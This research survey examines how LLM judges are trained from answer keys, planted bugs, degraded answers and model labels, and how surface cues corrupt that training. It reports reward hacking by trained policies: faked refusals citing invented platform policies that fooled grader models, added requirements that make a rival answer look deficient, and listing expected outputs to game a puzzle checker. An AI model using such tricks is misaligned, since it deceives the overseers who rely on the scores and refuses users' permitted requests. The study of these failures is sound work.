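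Duo and colleagues did this to train a better solver. They trained a model as a judge for 145 steps and then as a solver for 105, and it averaged 79.8% on five math tests. The same model scored 76.1% after 250 steps of training as a solver only, and its answers were longer. Single labels can also teach a judge to reject both answers when both are wrong, which a pairwise judge that always has to name a winner, like the one Guo and colleagues trained, cannot do.

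### Tests and planted bugs

For code, the direct approach is to sample programs from a policy and run each one against the problem's tests. Qin and colleagues labeled their training data this way. Their judge is given two programs, without the tests, and picks one. The data contthe mistakes that policies really make. For example, a policy may misread the task and write a clean program that does something else. The drawback is that every problem needs a good set of tests.

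RM-R1's code pairs, from a dataset called Code-Preference-Pairs, avoid this by having a model plant bugs in existing programs. The two versions are otherwise nearly the same, so the judge has to read the code closely, and any program can serve as a starting point. But the label is correct only if the original worked and the change broke it. If the model makes a harmless change, the pair contains two working programs. Running both versions through tests would catch this, but then the method would need tests again. The model may also leave a comment that points to the bug, and Chen and colleagues mention that the dataset's makers removed such comments. Bugs that a model plants on request may also differ from the ones it makes by accident.

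No published study compares the two methods with everything else held equal. Xu and colleagues tested other groups' judges on CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark of generated programs. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge scored 65.8%, while Guo and colleagues' judge of the same size, trained without planted bugs, scored 76.3%. The 7-billion-parameter versions scored 63.2% and 63.4%, respectively. Planted bugs gave no visible advantage, but the two training recipes differ in too many other ways to attribute RM-R1's lower score at 32 billion parameters to the bugs.

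### Whole solutions and single steps

A pair of whole solutions doesn't show where the incorrect one made its mistake. The two may use different methods, have different lengths, and differ from the first line. The judge can choose correctly by solving the problem and comparing final results, without reading either argument.

In Math-DPO-10K, which RM-R1 uses in full, the two answers share their opening steps and then differ at one step. The judge therefore has less to compare and gets little help from length or layout. It also can't always rely on the final result, because the error may come well before the end. Judging such pairs is closer to marking homework, and it seems more useful for problems that the judge can't solve alone.

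Labels for individual steps are harder to get right, though, because an answer key covers only the final result and a person or a model has to find the faulty step. PRM800K is a widely used set of math solutions that people labelled step by step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

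### When the check is wrong

A checker can pass a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). Programs that compare final answers with a key mostly produce false negatives. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the math answers that such programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. Often a right answer fails only because it is written differently from the key, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Four settings of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The low figures for science are a concern for the data used by Guo and colleagues and by TIR-Judge, since both draw on general questions from the web.

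Using pairs offers some protection against the checker's mistakes. If the checker misjudges only one answer in a pair, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the label is arbitrary but not reversed. The label is reversed only if the checker passes a wrong answer and fails a right one on the same prompt. When each solution is labeled on its own, every mistake reverses a label.

False negatives do the most damage with strong policies. On MATH-500, a sample of MATH problems, one rule-based checker failed 10.4% of the right answers and passed no wrong ones. If these mistakes were random, the share of failed answers that are actually right would be

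0.104p / (0.104p + 1 − p)

For a policy with a pass rate of 0.3, 4% of the answers marked wrong would be right ones in a format the checker didn't expect. That share rises to 9% at a pass rate of 0.5 and 66% at 0.95. Audits also find many such cases. In one set of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, 38.5% were right.

The checker's mistakes tend to cluster on particular prompts. This helps when the checker rejects every right answer to a prompt, because then no pair results. It hurts when two policies write the same result differently and the checker accepts only one version. Training then rewards the judge for preferring one notation, and the judge will learn that preference if this happens often enough.

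Using a language model as the checker doesn't solve the problem. On MATH-500, one such model failed 16.2% of the right answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones. At a pass rate of 0.5, and again assuming random mistakes, only 57% of the resulting pairs would have a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, and about 6% would have the two reversed. A model is more useful as a second checker that rereads only the answers the rule-based checker failed. If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, discarding the answers the model accepts lowers the share of bad pairs from the 66% above to about a third, which is still high.

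Tests for programs usually err in the opposite direction, passing wrong programs because a short list of tests misses bugs. Giving HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success by as much as 19% to 29%. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks it tried. Added tests can also be wrong. On another Python benchmark, a longer set of tests failed some programs that the original tests had passed, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak ones, 61.9% were defective and failed even the reference solution.

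When weak tests pass a buggy program and fail another, the label is often defensible, because the program that passed may still be the better of the two. But if the judge notices the bug and counts it as a serious fault, it may choose the other program and lose the reward. Over many examples, this teaches the judge to overlook the bugs that the tests miss.

### Right answers that don't deserve to win

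A policy can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose it knows the answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets about 55% right, and about 27% of its right answers are lucky guesses. An answer key can't distinguish these guesses from the answers the policy knew. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find a rule, but the checker looked only at the rule's predictions. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models listed the expected predictions one by one instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

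Whether this makes the label wrong depends on what the judge is for. If the aim is to pick the answer most likely to be correct, a lucky answer is still better than a wrong one. If the judge is supposed to assess reasoning, training on the label rewards it for ignoring a flawed argument. The problem is worse for single solutions, because the judge has to call the lucky solution right rather than just better than another. Guo and Duo both remove the policy's thinking, which may hide some evidence of guessing, since a guess can look quite confident in the final text. Lucky answers are less likely on proofs and long derivations than on multiple-choice questions or problems whose answers are small whole numbers.

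A check can't rank two correct answers that differ in quality. If one program is clear and fast and another is slow and tangled, but both pass the tests, the procedure never pairs them. The judge therefore gets no training on what is probably the most common choice it will face with a strong policy. In Qin and colleagues' test, all four programs passed on nearly two-thirds of the problems. Human labels such as HelpSteer3's, which also reward readable code, can provide this training, as long as the judge's instructions make clear when style matters.

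Checkable labels also don't reflect how wrong an answer is. A careful solution with a slip in its last line gets the same label as nonsense, and both rank below a correct number with no working. This is probably what one wants from a judge that supplies the reward in math training, but a student asking for an explanation might well prefer the careful solution.

### Do weak policies prepare a judge for strong ones?

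Most of the answers in these datasets come from small open models, because they take little compute to run and make plenty of mistakes. The judge may later have to assess a much stronger policy, whose mistakes look different. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well language models judge solutions written by weaker and stronger models. They recognized right solutions well throughout, but caught far fewer of the wrong ones when a strong model had written them. This was true in three domains and for nearly every model tested. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easier to spot than when a strong model makes a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reasons consistently from it. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that the checking model caught fell from 68% to 17% as the writers got stronger.

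These results show that strong models' errors are harder to find, but training on weak models' errors may still help a judge find them. Qin and colleagues have the most direct evidence. Their 1.7-billion-parameter judge learned mainly from older problems, with programs from two open Qwen models that are weak on the test problems. When the judge chose among their programs, it picked a working one for only 26.7% of the problems with one model and 38.9% with the other, compared with 84.7% with DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Yet on the problems where some of DeepSeek's programs passed and some failed, the judge chose a passing one 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice.

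The judge did have some help from stronger policies. Qin and colleagues set aside a small collection of newer or harder problems, with programs written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and OpenAI's o4-mini. Training on this collection alone lowered accuracy on hard problems by 2.3 points, and adding it to the older data didn't raise accuracy. Instead, after each training step, they gave more weight to older examples that had improved the judge's results on the collection, and less to the others. This raised accuracy on hard problems by 2.6 points compared with using the older data alone.

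The percentages imply that there were 61 hard problems, so a gain of 2.6 points is fewer than two problems. The small collection differed from the older data in difficulty and date as well as in which policies wrote the programs, so the gain can't be attributed to stronger policies alone. Choosing at random gave a working program on 54.9% of the hard problems, and the final judge's choices gave one on 73.8%. Since the small collection added only 2.6 points, most of that difference comes from the older data and the base model's existing ability.

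Guo and colleagues' experiment with a policy provides only limited evidence on this point. They used their 32-billion-parameter judge to train a policy on questions without answer keys, and the policy improved steadily on two tests of knowledge and science. But the policy was the same 7-billion-parameter model that had written some of the judge's training answers, and the questions used to train the judge and the policy both came from the WebInstruct family. At least at the start, then, the judge was scoring answers similar to those it had trained on.

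*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended math, reports a more hopeful result. Three strong models each checked their own solutions step by step, and they judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that a judge needn't be as strong as the policy. But the comparison sets a low bar, because a model that approved every step would score the same as a checker as it had as a writer. Beating that score shows that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, though it doesn't show how many of their errors they caught.

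It is still safest to include answers from policies about as strong as those the judge will evaluate. On easy questions, these policies give the fewest usable pairs and the most mislabelled ones. Harder questions reduce both problems. At a pass rate of 0.5, four answers give a usable pair 88% of the time, and with the MATH-500 checker only 9% of the rejected answers would actually be right. For the strongest models, it is hard to find enough questions that they fail half the time and that have a reliable answer key.

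## Pairs made by degrading an answer or labelled by another model

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, and no program can check a wedding toast or advice about a difficult landlord. To get pairs for such prompts without paying annotators, researchers can have a model write an answer that ought to be worse than another, so that they know the label in advance. They can also have a strong model read two existing answers and pick the better one.

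A program can verify only that the judge's verdict matches the stored label, although papers on judges often call the resulting task "verifiable". Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, describe J1 as turning both math problems and ordinary user prompts into judging tasks with verifiable rewards. The label for a math pair depends on an answer key. The label for a degraded pair depends on the assumption that the deliberate change made the answer worse, and the label for a model-labelled pair depends on the assumption that the model chose well.

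### Answering a different question

The simplest way to get a bad answer is to ask for one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, tried this but had more success with an indirect method:

1. Take an instruction that a real user wrote. Theirs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Have a model answer it. This is the chosen answer.
3. Show the model the instruction and the answer, and ask for a modified instruction that is closely related but doesn't mean the same thing.
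4. Have the model write a good answer to the modified instruction. This becomes the rejected answer to the original.
5. Put the two answers in random order and hide the modified instruction from the judge.

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for six that takes less than an hour. The model writes a chickpea curry recipe that serves six and takes 40 minutes. It then changes the request to ask for a vegetarian dinner to cook ahead and freeze, and answers the new request with a lasagne recipe that serves four and takes two hours. The judge receives the original request and both recipes. Both are well written, so the judge has to detect that the lasagne takes too long and feeds too few people.

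A judge trained on deliberately bad answers scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for one trained on answers to modified instructions. A model asked to write a bad answer will probably make it bad in obvious ways, which would explain the lower score. Chen and colleagues also make degraded pairs in RIGHTDIFF by planting bugs, but there one could run tests to confirm the damage, which isn't possible for the lasagne example.

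Three overlapping groups of researchers at Meta trained judges on much the same degraded pairs in three ways. Wang and colleagues had Mixtral sort the WildChat prompts by category, kept 20,582 that it classed as reasoning, and had it write both answers to each. For every pair, they sampled 15 judgments and randomly kept one of those whose verdict matched the label. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B to imitate these judgments, had the improved judge write new ones, and repeated this for five rounds.

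Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, reused these answers to train a judge called EvalPlanner. Their set has 17,588 WildChat and 4,141 math pairs. EvalPlanner writes a plan for judging the answers after seeing only the prompt, then carries it out. Saha and colleagues sampled five plans per prompt and eight attempts at each plan, and trained the judge to prefer attempts that reached the labelled verdict over attempts that didn't. J1 uses the same data but trains with GRPO. Whitehouse and colleagues report the set as 17,000 WildChat and 5,000 math pairs.

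### When the rejected answer is just as good

The method fails when the modified instruction has the same answer as the original. Wang and colleagues print a training example in which this seems to have happened. A user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers use the same formula and get 35%, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. In the accompanying judgment, the judge finds both answers correct and clear, then prefers "percentage difference" as the more specific term. Many textbooks define percentage difference relative to the average of the two numbers, which would give about 30%, so the rejected term is arguably more accurate. Training on this example teaches the judge to invent a reason for an unfounded preference.

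It is hard to say how often this happens. Wang and colleagues discard a pair if none of the 15 judgments match the label, but this catches few failures. If the answers are equally good and the judge picks at random, the pair passes with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁵, or more than 99.99%. If the rejected answer is clearly better and the judge agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the pair still passes with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%.

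With GRPO, failed pairs can have a disproportionately large influence. Suppose that 5% of the pairs have equally good answers and the judge guesses on them, while on the other 95% each rollout matches the label 98% of the time. With J1's five rollouts per prompt, about 94% of the groups for failed pairs would contain both verdicts, compared with about 10% for sound pairs. Only these mixed groups change the judge, and failed pairs would supply about a third of them. The effects of failed pairs would mostly cancel out if their labels were random, but the labels aren't quite random, because the chosen answer always responds to the user's own words and the rejected one to a paraphrase.

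The method can also work very well on a prompt with a definite answer. In an example from Whitehouse and colleagues, the user describes the order of a table, a bag and a box in a line, and asks whether the arrangement is possible. The original description contradicts itself, so the chosen answer says the arrangement is impossible. The rejected answer was written for a modified description that is consistent, so it says the arrangement is possible, which is wrong for the original. The label is as reliable here as one from an answer key, though no program had to check either answer.

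### What the judges gained

Wang and colleagues' judge, trained on degraded pairs, rose from 75.4% on RewardBench to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2 gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% after four, compared with 87.7% for the degraded pairs after four. By this measure, the degraded pairs were about as good as the human-labelled ones.

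Much of the gain came in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Many pairs in that category come from LLMBar, a test set in which the rejected answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. The rejected answers in the training pairs have the same flaw, so the judge may have learned to spot that particular flaw. This can't be the whole explanation, because degraded pairs made from WildChat's coding prompts slightly lowered the Chat Hard score, to 55.9%.

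Saha and colleagues' results also suggest that degraded pairs explain only part of the improvement. They trained one version of EvalPlanner on 2,500 WildChat pairs and another on 2,500 math pairs. On Chat Hard, the starting model scored 70.2%, the version trained on math 79.8%, and the version trained on WildChat 82.9%. Math pairs alone therefore produced most of the gain on difficult chat. On reasoning, the version trained on math scored higher than the one trained on WildChat, 93.4% compared with 89.3%.

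Wang and colleagues also measured how often their judge agreed with people. On MT-Bench, where people compared chatbots' answers, agreement rose from 77.8% before training to 78.9% after. GPT-4's agreement was only 79.1%, so there may have been little room to improve. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, whose annotators had clear guidelines, the judge's agreement rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

J1's results show a similar split between the human votes in PPE Preference and the checkable answers in PPE Correctness. Whitehouse and colleagues report these scores:

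| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |

At 70 billion parameters, J1 gained 7.2 points on Correctness but only 0.4 on Preference, or about 40 of the 10,200 pairs tested. One might have expected the larger gain to be on Preference, since more than three-quarters of the training pairs came from WildChat.

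This is probably partly because the votes are hard to predict. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored only 68.0%, so a perfect recipe might not have gained much more. The smaller J1 judge, which started further behind, did gain 3.9 points. But DeepSeek-BTRM, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters trained on 237,000 pairs, reached 68.3%, so J1 probably failed to learn some preferences that a smaller model can learn.

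The pairs themselves probably explain the rest. A degraded answer fails because it does something other than what the user asked, so the judge learns to check answers against the request. Arena visitors often choose between two answers that both do what they asked, and then tone or layout may decide the vote. On FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs in which only one answer meets all the user's constraints, the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge improved from 52.2% to 69.3%. The prompts also matter. Wang and colleagues picked WildChat prompts that call for reasoning, and found that the full collection has a larger share of prompts about relationships and entertainment. Saha and colleagues probably took their pairs from that selection, in which case J1's "chat" data includes fairly little casual conversation.

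### Labels from another model

A model that labels existing answers doesn't need a planted flaw and can compare the answers on anything, including tone. For *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues sampled 80,000 prompts from the open training collection Tülu 3. The same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote both answers to each prompt, so their style couldn't reveal a stronger author, and GPT-4o picked the better answer.

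GPT-4o influenced other training data besides these 80,000 pairs. Guo and colleagues also used a second set of 80,000 pairs from Tülu 3's own preference data. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o labelled that data by rating four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Together the two sets made up a quarter of the training mix for the 32-billion-parameter judge and two-sevenths for the 7-billion one. Most of the rest came from Skywork-80K, where the reward model ArmoRM supplied most of the labels.

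GPT-4o's labels are only a rough guide to what users like. Whitehouse and colleagues list its agreement with Arena voters on PPE Preference as 67.1%. Some of the disagreements surely come from careless votes, but a judge trained on GPT-4o's labels cannot learn which ones.

### An experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the standard

A model that labels a judge's training data can also grade every policy trained against that judge, which would be very expensive to do with people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They treated its scores as correct by definition, trained smaller judges on them, trained policies against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies.

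They took 100,000 items from Tülu 3's preference data, each with a prompt and two answers. In the main experiments, gpt-oss-120b scored the answers one at a time from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples after filtering. The judges were Qwen3 models. Some, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned by imitation to output a score without reasoning. Others, with up to 8 billion, first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

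reward = 1 − (judge's score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² / 81

An error of one point lowers the reward by about 0.01 and an error of three points by 0.11, while an output without a valid score gets −1. The GRPO stage mainly fixed formatting. It reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those where the judge repeated itself without stopping, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 117,000 other Tülu 3 prompts, for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means the judge's scores always match gpt-oss-120b's and 0 means their agreement is no better than chance.

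| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fool the judge but not gpt-oss-120b |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.7 | Fool the judge but not gpt-oss-120b |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fool the judge but not gpt-oss-120b |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Score high with both |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Score high with both |

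Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. Most reached the judge's top score of 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell. Using a larger judge delayed the exploitation, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented it. Agreement on ordinary answers predicted the outcome poorly, since the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned did.

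When policies were trained with the two larger judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's scores for them kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The answers show that the rising scores did not mean the policies were improving. In one case, the user asks for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy refuses, claiming that "platform policy" forbids it to write text. It then adds a line that imitates the end of its answer, a comment praising the refusal, and an invented policy that bans the request. gpt-oss-120b treats the invented policy as real and gives the answer a 9.

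Liu and colleagues read 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same trick throughout. They rewrote the grading prompt to warn against it, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades Arena-Hard. On that test's creative writing prompts, the Llama policy's answers beat the baseline model's 89.6% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5's did. On the test's hard prompts, they won only 39.1% of the time.

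Comparing answers in pairs didn't help. In a smaller experiment, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to match gpt-oss-120b's choice in 94.8% of pairs. The Llama policy trained against it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. The policy got these scores by adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met, which made the other answer seem to fall short.

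Most judges in this field learn by reinforcement learning from verdicts alone, without their labeller's reasoning, as the GRPO-only judges here did. Policies trained against those judges exploited weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so their outputs did not score well with it. The judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning apparently became so similar to it that outputs which won undeserved high scores from them also did so from gpt-oss-120b. Longer reasoning seems to have increased this similarity. When Liu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter judge imitate reasoning of about 40 tokens instead of about 980, agreement fell from 89.3 to 79.9 and policies exploited the judge more severely.

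The usual remedy for an exploited judge is to collect the policy's new answers, label them, and retrain the judge. That wouldn't have worked here with gpt-oss-120b as the labeller, because it would have given the fake refusals a 9. The new labels would have to come from a different source, such as a person, who would recognise the fake refusals immediately.

### Can a judge outgrow its labeller?

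It may seem obvious that a judge can't be better than the model that labelled its data. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The judge earns the most reward by matching every label.
2. The labeller makes mistakes, so some labels are wrong.
3. On those pairs, the judge earns more by repeating the mistake than by being right.
4. The labels are the judge's only source of information about which answers are good.
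5. So the best a trained judge can do is to equal its labeller.

The first three steps hold for any single pair, but a judge can only repeat a mistake it can predict. Suppose the labeller is wrong on a random 15% of pairs. A judge that is right a fraction q of the time matches the label with probability 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q), or 0.15 + 0.7q. This is highest when q = 1, so the judge gets the most reward by always being right. If the labeller instead makes the same kind of mistake every time, as gpt-oss-120b does with invented policies, the judge gets more reward by copying that mistake.

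The fourth step is clearly false for a language model that can solve problems. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on labels from GPT-4o and the public preference sets, leaving out the new math pairs they had checked against answer keys. For each question from the MATH dataset, the judge compared 32 answers in a knockout tournament to choose the best one. It chose a correct answer 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o on the same task. The judge was better at math than one of its main labellers, probably even before it was trained on the labels, and that training didn't remove its advantage.

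Guo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o on RewardBench, by 91.2% to 86.7%. They also had GPT-4o and their two judges each label pairs of answers to the same 80,000 prompts, then trained a copy of one policy on each set of labels. The policies scored 51.9 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with the smaller judge's and 55.4 with the larger judge's. The margins of error are two to three points either way, so the judges' labels were at least about as useful as GPT-4o's, and perhaps better.

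These results don't show that training on a model's labels alone can make a judge better than that model. The judges started from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the 32-billion-parameter judge's training mix included checkable pairs. Its lead over GPT-4o on RewardBench was largest in reasoning, and it was slightly behind in the ordinary chat category, by 94.7% to 96.1%. On PandaLM, a test set with human preference labels, it scored 78.8%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 78.7%.

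The gpt-oss-120b experiment can't settle the question either, because it counts every disagreement with the labeller as the judge's mistake. A fairer test would train a judge on one model's labels alone, start from a base model that is no better than the labeller at judging, and compare the judge and the labeller with careful human verdicts on chat. If the judge agreed with those verdicts more often than the labeller did, its advantage would have to come from averaging out the labeller's random mistakes.

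The argument doesn't apply in this form to degraded pairs, because no model has to decide which of two answers is better. The model only has to write a good answer and then a flawed one, and what the judge learns depends on which flaws the model plants. But the method still relies indirectly on people's judgment. Wang and colleagues note that they need a starting model that already matches human preferences reasonably well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly points out that many self-trained judges still depend on prompts that people wrote or judging formats that people designed.

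## Surface cues that give the label away

A judge can learn nothing about quality from a preference pair even when the label is right. Suppose the script that built a dataset left a blank line at the end of every rejected answer. A judge will match every label if it looks for the blank line, without reading either answer. The blank line is a surface cue, a feature that predicts the label without bearing on which answer is better. Surface cues are a separate problem from label noise, where some labels are wrong, so people who rechecked the labels could agree with all of them and never notice the cue.

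The verdict reward makes surface cues dangerous because a rollout that guesses from the cue earns as much as one that reasons well. On a hard pair, guessing from the cue earns more on average. Suppose two of eight rollouts look for the blank line and match the label, while the other six try to solve the problem and four of them match. With six matches, the advantages are again +0.58 for a match and −1.73 for a miss, so the two guesses average +0.58 and the other six rollouts average −0.19. Training favors the cue wherever it is more accurate than the judge's own reasoning. Once all eight rollouts rely on it, their advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing more from the pair.

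Judges are more exposed to this than models that solve math problems, because a guess between two verdicts is right far more often than a guess at a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with the human annotators' reasons. Flawed critiques accompanied 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge and 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On math problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The figures for judges may be too high, since a sound reason that the annotator didn't mention can count as flawed. A flawed critique also doesn't prove that the judge used a surface cue.

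### The stray marker in Skywork-80K

While preparing the data for RM-R1, Chen and colleagues found a surface cue in the pairs that Skywork-80K takes from Magpie Ultra. The rejected answers consistently contained a stray marker of the kind that opens a speaker's turn in a chat transcript, and the chosen answers didn't. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the chosen ones were typically a single turn. The model that wrote the rejected answers probably failed to stop and went on to invent the user's next message and a reply to it. Such an answer is usually the worse one, so most of the labels may well be right.

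Chen and colleagues put the affected share at about 30% of the collection. Liu and colleagues list 27,785 Magpie Ultra pairs in the first version, or 34%. The two figures agree after subtracting the roughly 5,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues removed for the second version, which Chen and colleagues used. Most of the affected pairs are math and code problems. A small judge often gets these wrong by reasoning, so using the marker worked much better.

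Chen and colleagues dropped the whole source. They could have kept the pairs by cutting off each rejected answer at the first marker, but the remaining text might have been as good as the chosen answer, which would have made the label meaningless.

They don't report results for a judge trained with the source left in, so we can't tell from their experiments how much harm it does. The evidence from scalar models is mixed. Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs and still ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024. But in the PPE Correctness scores listed by Whitehouse and colleagues, it picked the right answer in only 46.2% of math pairs, compared with 71.0% for ArmoRM, which had labelled most of its training data. We would expect this if the model had learned the marker instead of learning about math. However, it beat ArmoRM on code by 69.1% to 54.0%, even though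 the marker affected code pairs too.

The marker would do little harm once the judge was in use, because a fully trained policy rarely produces one. The bigger problem is probably the waste of at least 20,000 math and code pairs that could have helped train the judge.

### Length, formatting and authorship

Length is harder to deal with than a stray marker, because longer answers sometimes are better. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a model that used only the text of the answers matched 72% of preference labels, and adding their length raised this to 75%. The gain doesn't show whether the people who preferred longer answers had good reason to. A policy can also exploit length easily, because it only has to add words.

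Surface cues can give labels away in benchmarks as well as in training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2 for such cues and found that stock phrases, headers and length were associated with the labels. A judge that learned the same associations in training could score higher on the benchmark without judging any better.

The identity of the model that wrote an answer is another cue, and deleting the name doesn't hide it. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines EmoPrefer, a dataset of paired descriptions of the emotions in videos. A simple statistical model received only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. It predicted the labels about as well as fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, including some that had the video. A classifier that only counted words identified which model wrote a description 99.5%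 of the time.

A judge can reasonably prefer answers from the stronger model when it compares different models, but this preference is useless when the judge supplies the reward for training a policy, because all the answers then come from that policy. Taking both answers in each pair used to train the judge from the same model removes the cue. Guo and colleagues did this for the pairs that GPT-4o labelled.

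Some cues come from the way people build the pairs, such as the comments that models can leave beside planted bugs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a similar leak in a task about patent claims. Each model read eight retrieved passages per claim, but for 99.7% of the positive cases and none of the negative ones, the file also included the reference that the patent examiner had cited. A model could have found nearly all the answers by counting passages, so the researchers withdrew the task.

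### Answer order

If the chosen answer always came first, a judge could earn full reward by always picking the first answer. Shuffling the answers removes this cue from the data, but many judges also have their own position bias, meaning their verdict depends on which answer comes first.

Ordinary accuracy can hide position bias. Before J1's training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict on 44.1% of PPE Correctness pairs when Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the answers, even though its accuracy was about 54% in either order.

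To fix this, they trained the judge on both orders of each pair. They either rewarded each verdict separately or gave a joint reward only when both verdicts were right. In the table, "both right" is the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders, and "changed" is the share where its verdict depended on the order.

| 8B judge | JudgeBench, both right | JudgeBench, changed | PPE Correctness, both right | PPE Correctness, changed |
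|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order | 36.6 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 42.0 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, joint reward | 45.4 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

On JudgeBench, the gain from showing the judge both orders was 19 of 350 pairs. On the much larger PPE Correctness set, the verdict changed just as often as with one random order. Showing both orders therefore seems to do little by itself. The evidence for the joint reward is stronger, because that reward reduced changed verdicts on both benchmarks.

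Suppose the judge can't tell which answer is better. If it always votes for A, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so with separate rewards it earns an average of 0.5 per verdict. Flipping a coin would earn the same, so separate rewards don't discourage always voting for A. Under the joint reward, always voting for A earns nothing, while coin flips earn 0.25 on average and a consistent, correct judge earns 1.

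The joint reward doesn't protect against cues inside the answers, though. A judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent, so if the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, the judge earns 0.65 under either scheme.

### Pairs that contradict the cue

One remedy is to add pairs in which the cue favors the wrong answer. OffsetBias, one of the sources in Skywork-80K, does this for length and several other biases. According to Liu and colleagues, strong models wrote its rejected answers, which look well-formed but contain specific errors. A judge that relies on polish or length will lose reward on these pairs.

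Pairs in which a surface cue points to the wrong answer can cancel that cue only if there are enough of them. OffsetBias supplies 8,504 of the 72,146 pairs in RM-R1's training mix. Even if the longer answer were wrong in all of them, picking the longer answer would still be right more than half the time across the mix if it was right in more than 56.7% of the other pairs. If it was right in 65% of the other pairs, bringing its overall accuracy down to 50% would take about 19,000 pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

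Answers in OffsetBias average 222 tokens, compared with 584 in the largest Magpie source, so a judge could learn to distrust length when both answers are short and rely on it otherwise. Balancing length within each source is safer than using one source to offset another.

Liu and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the OffsetBias group at 81.8% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category. A Llama model of the same size trained on Preference 700K scored 67.3%. The gap is encouraging, but the models differed in more than the OffsetBias pairs, and neither was a reasoning judge.

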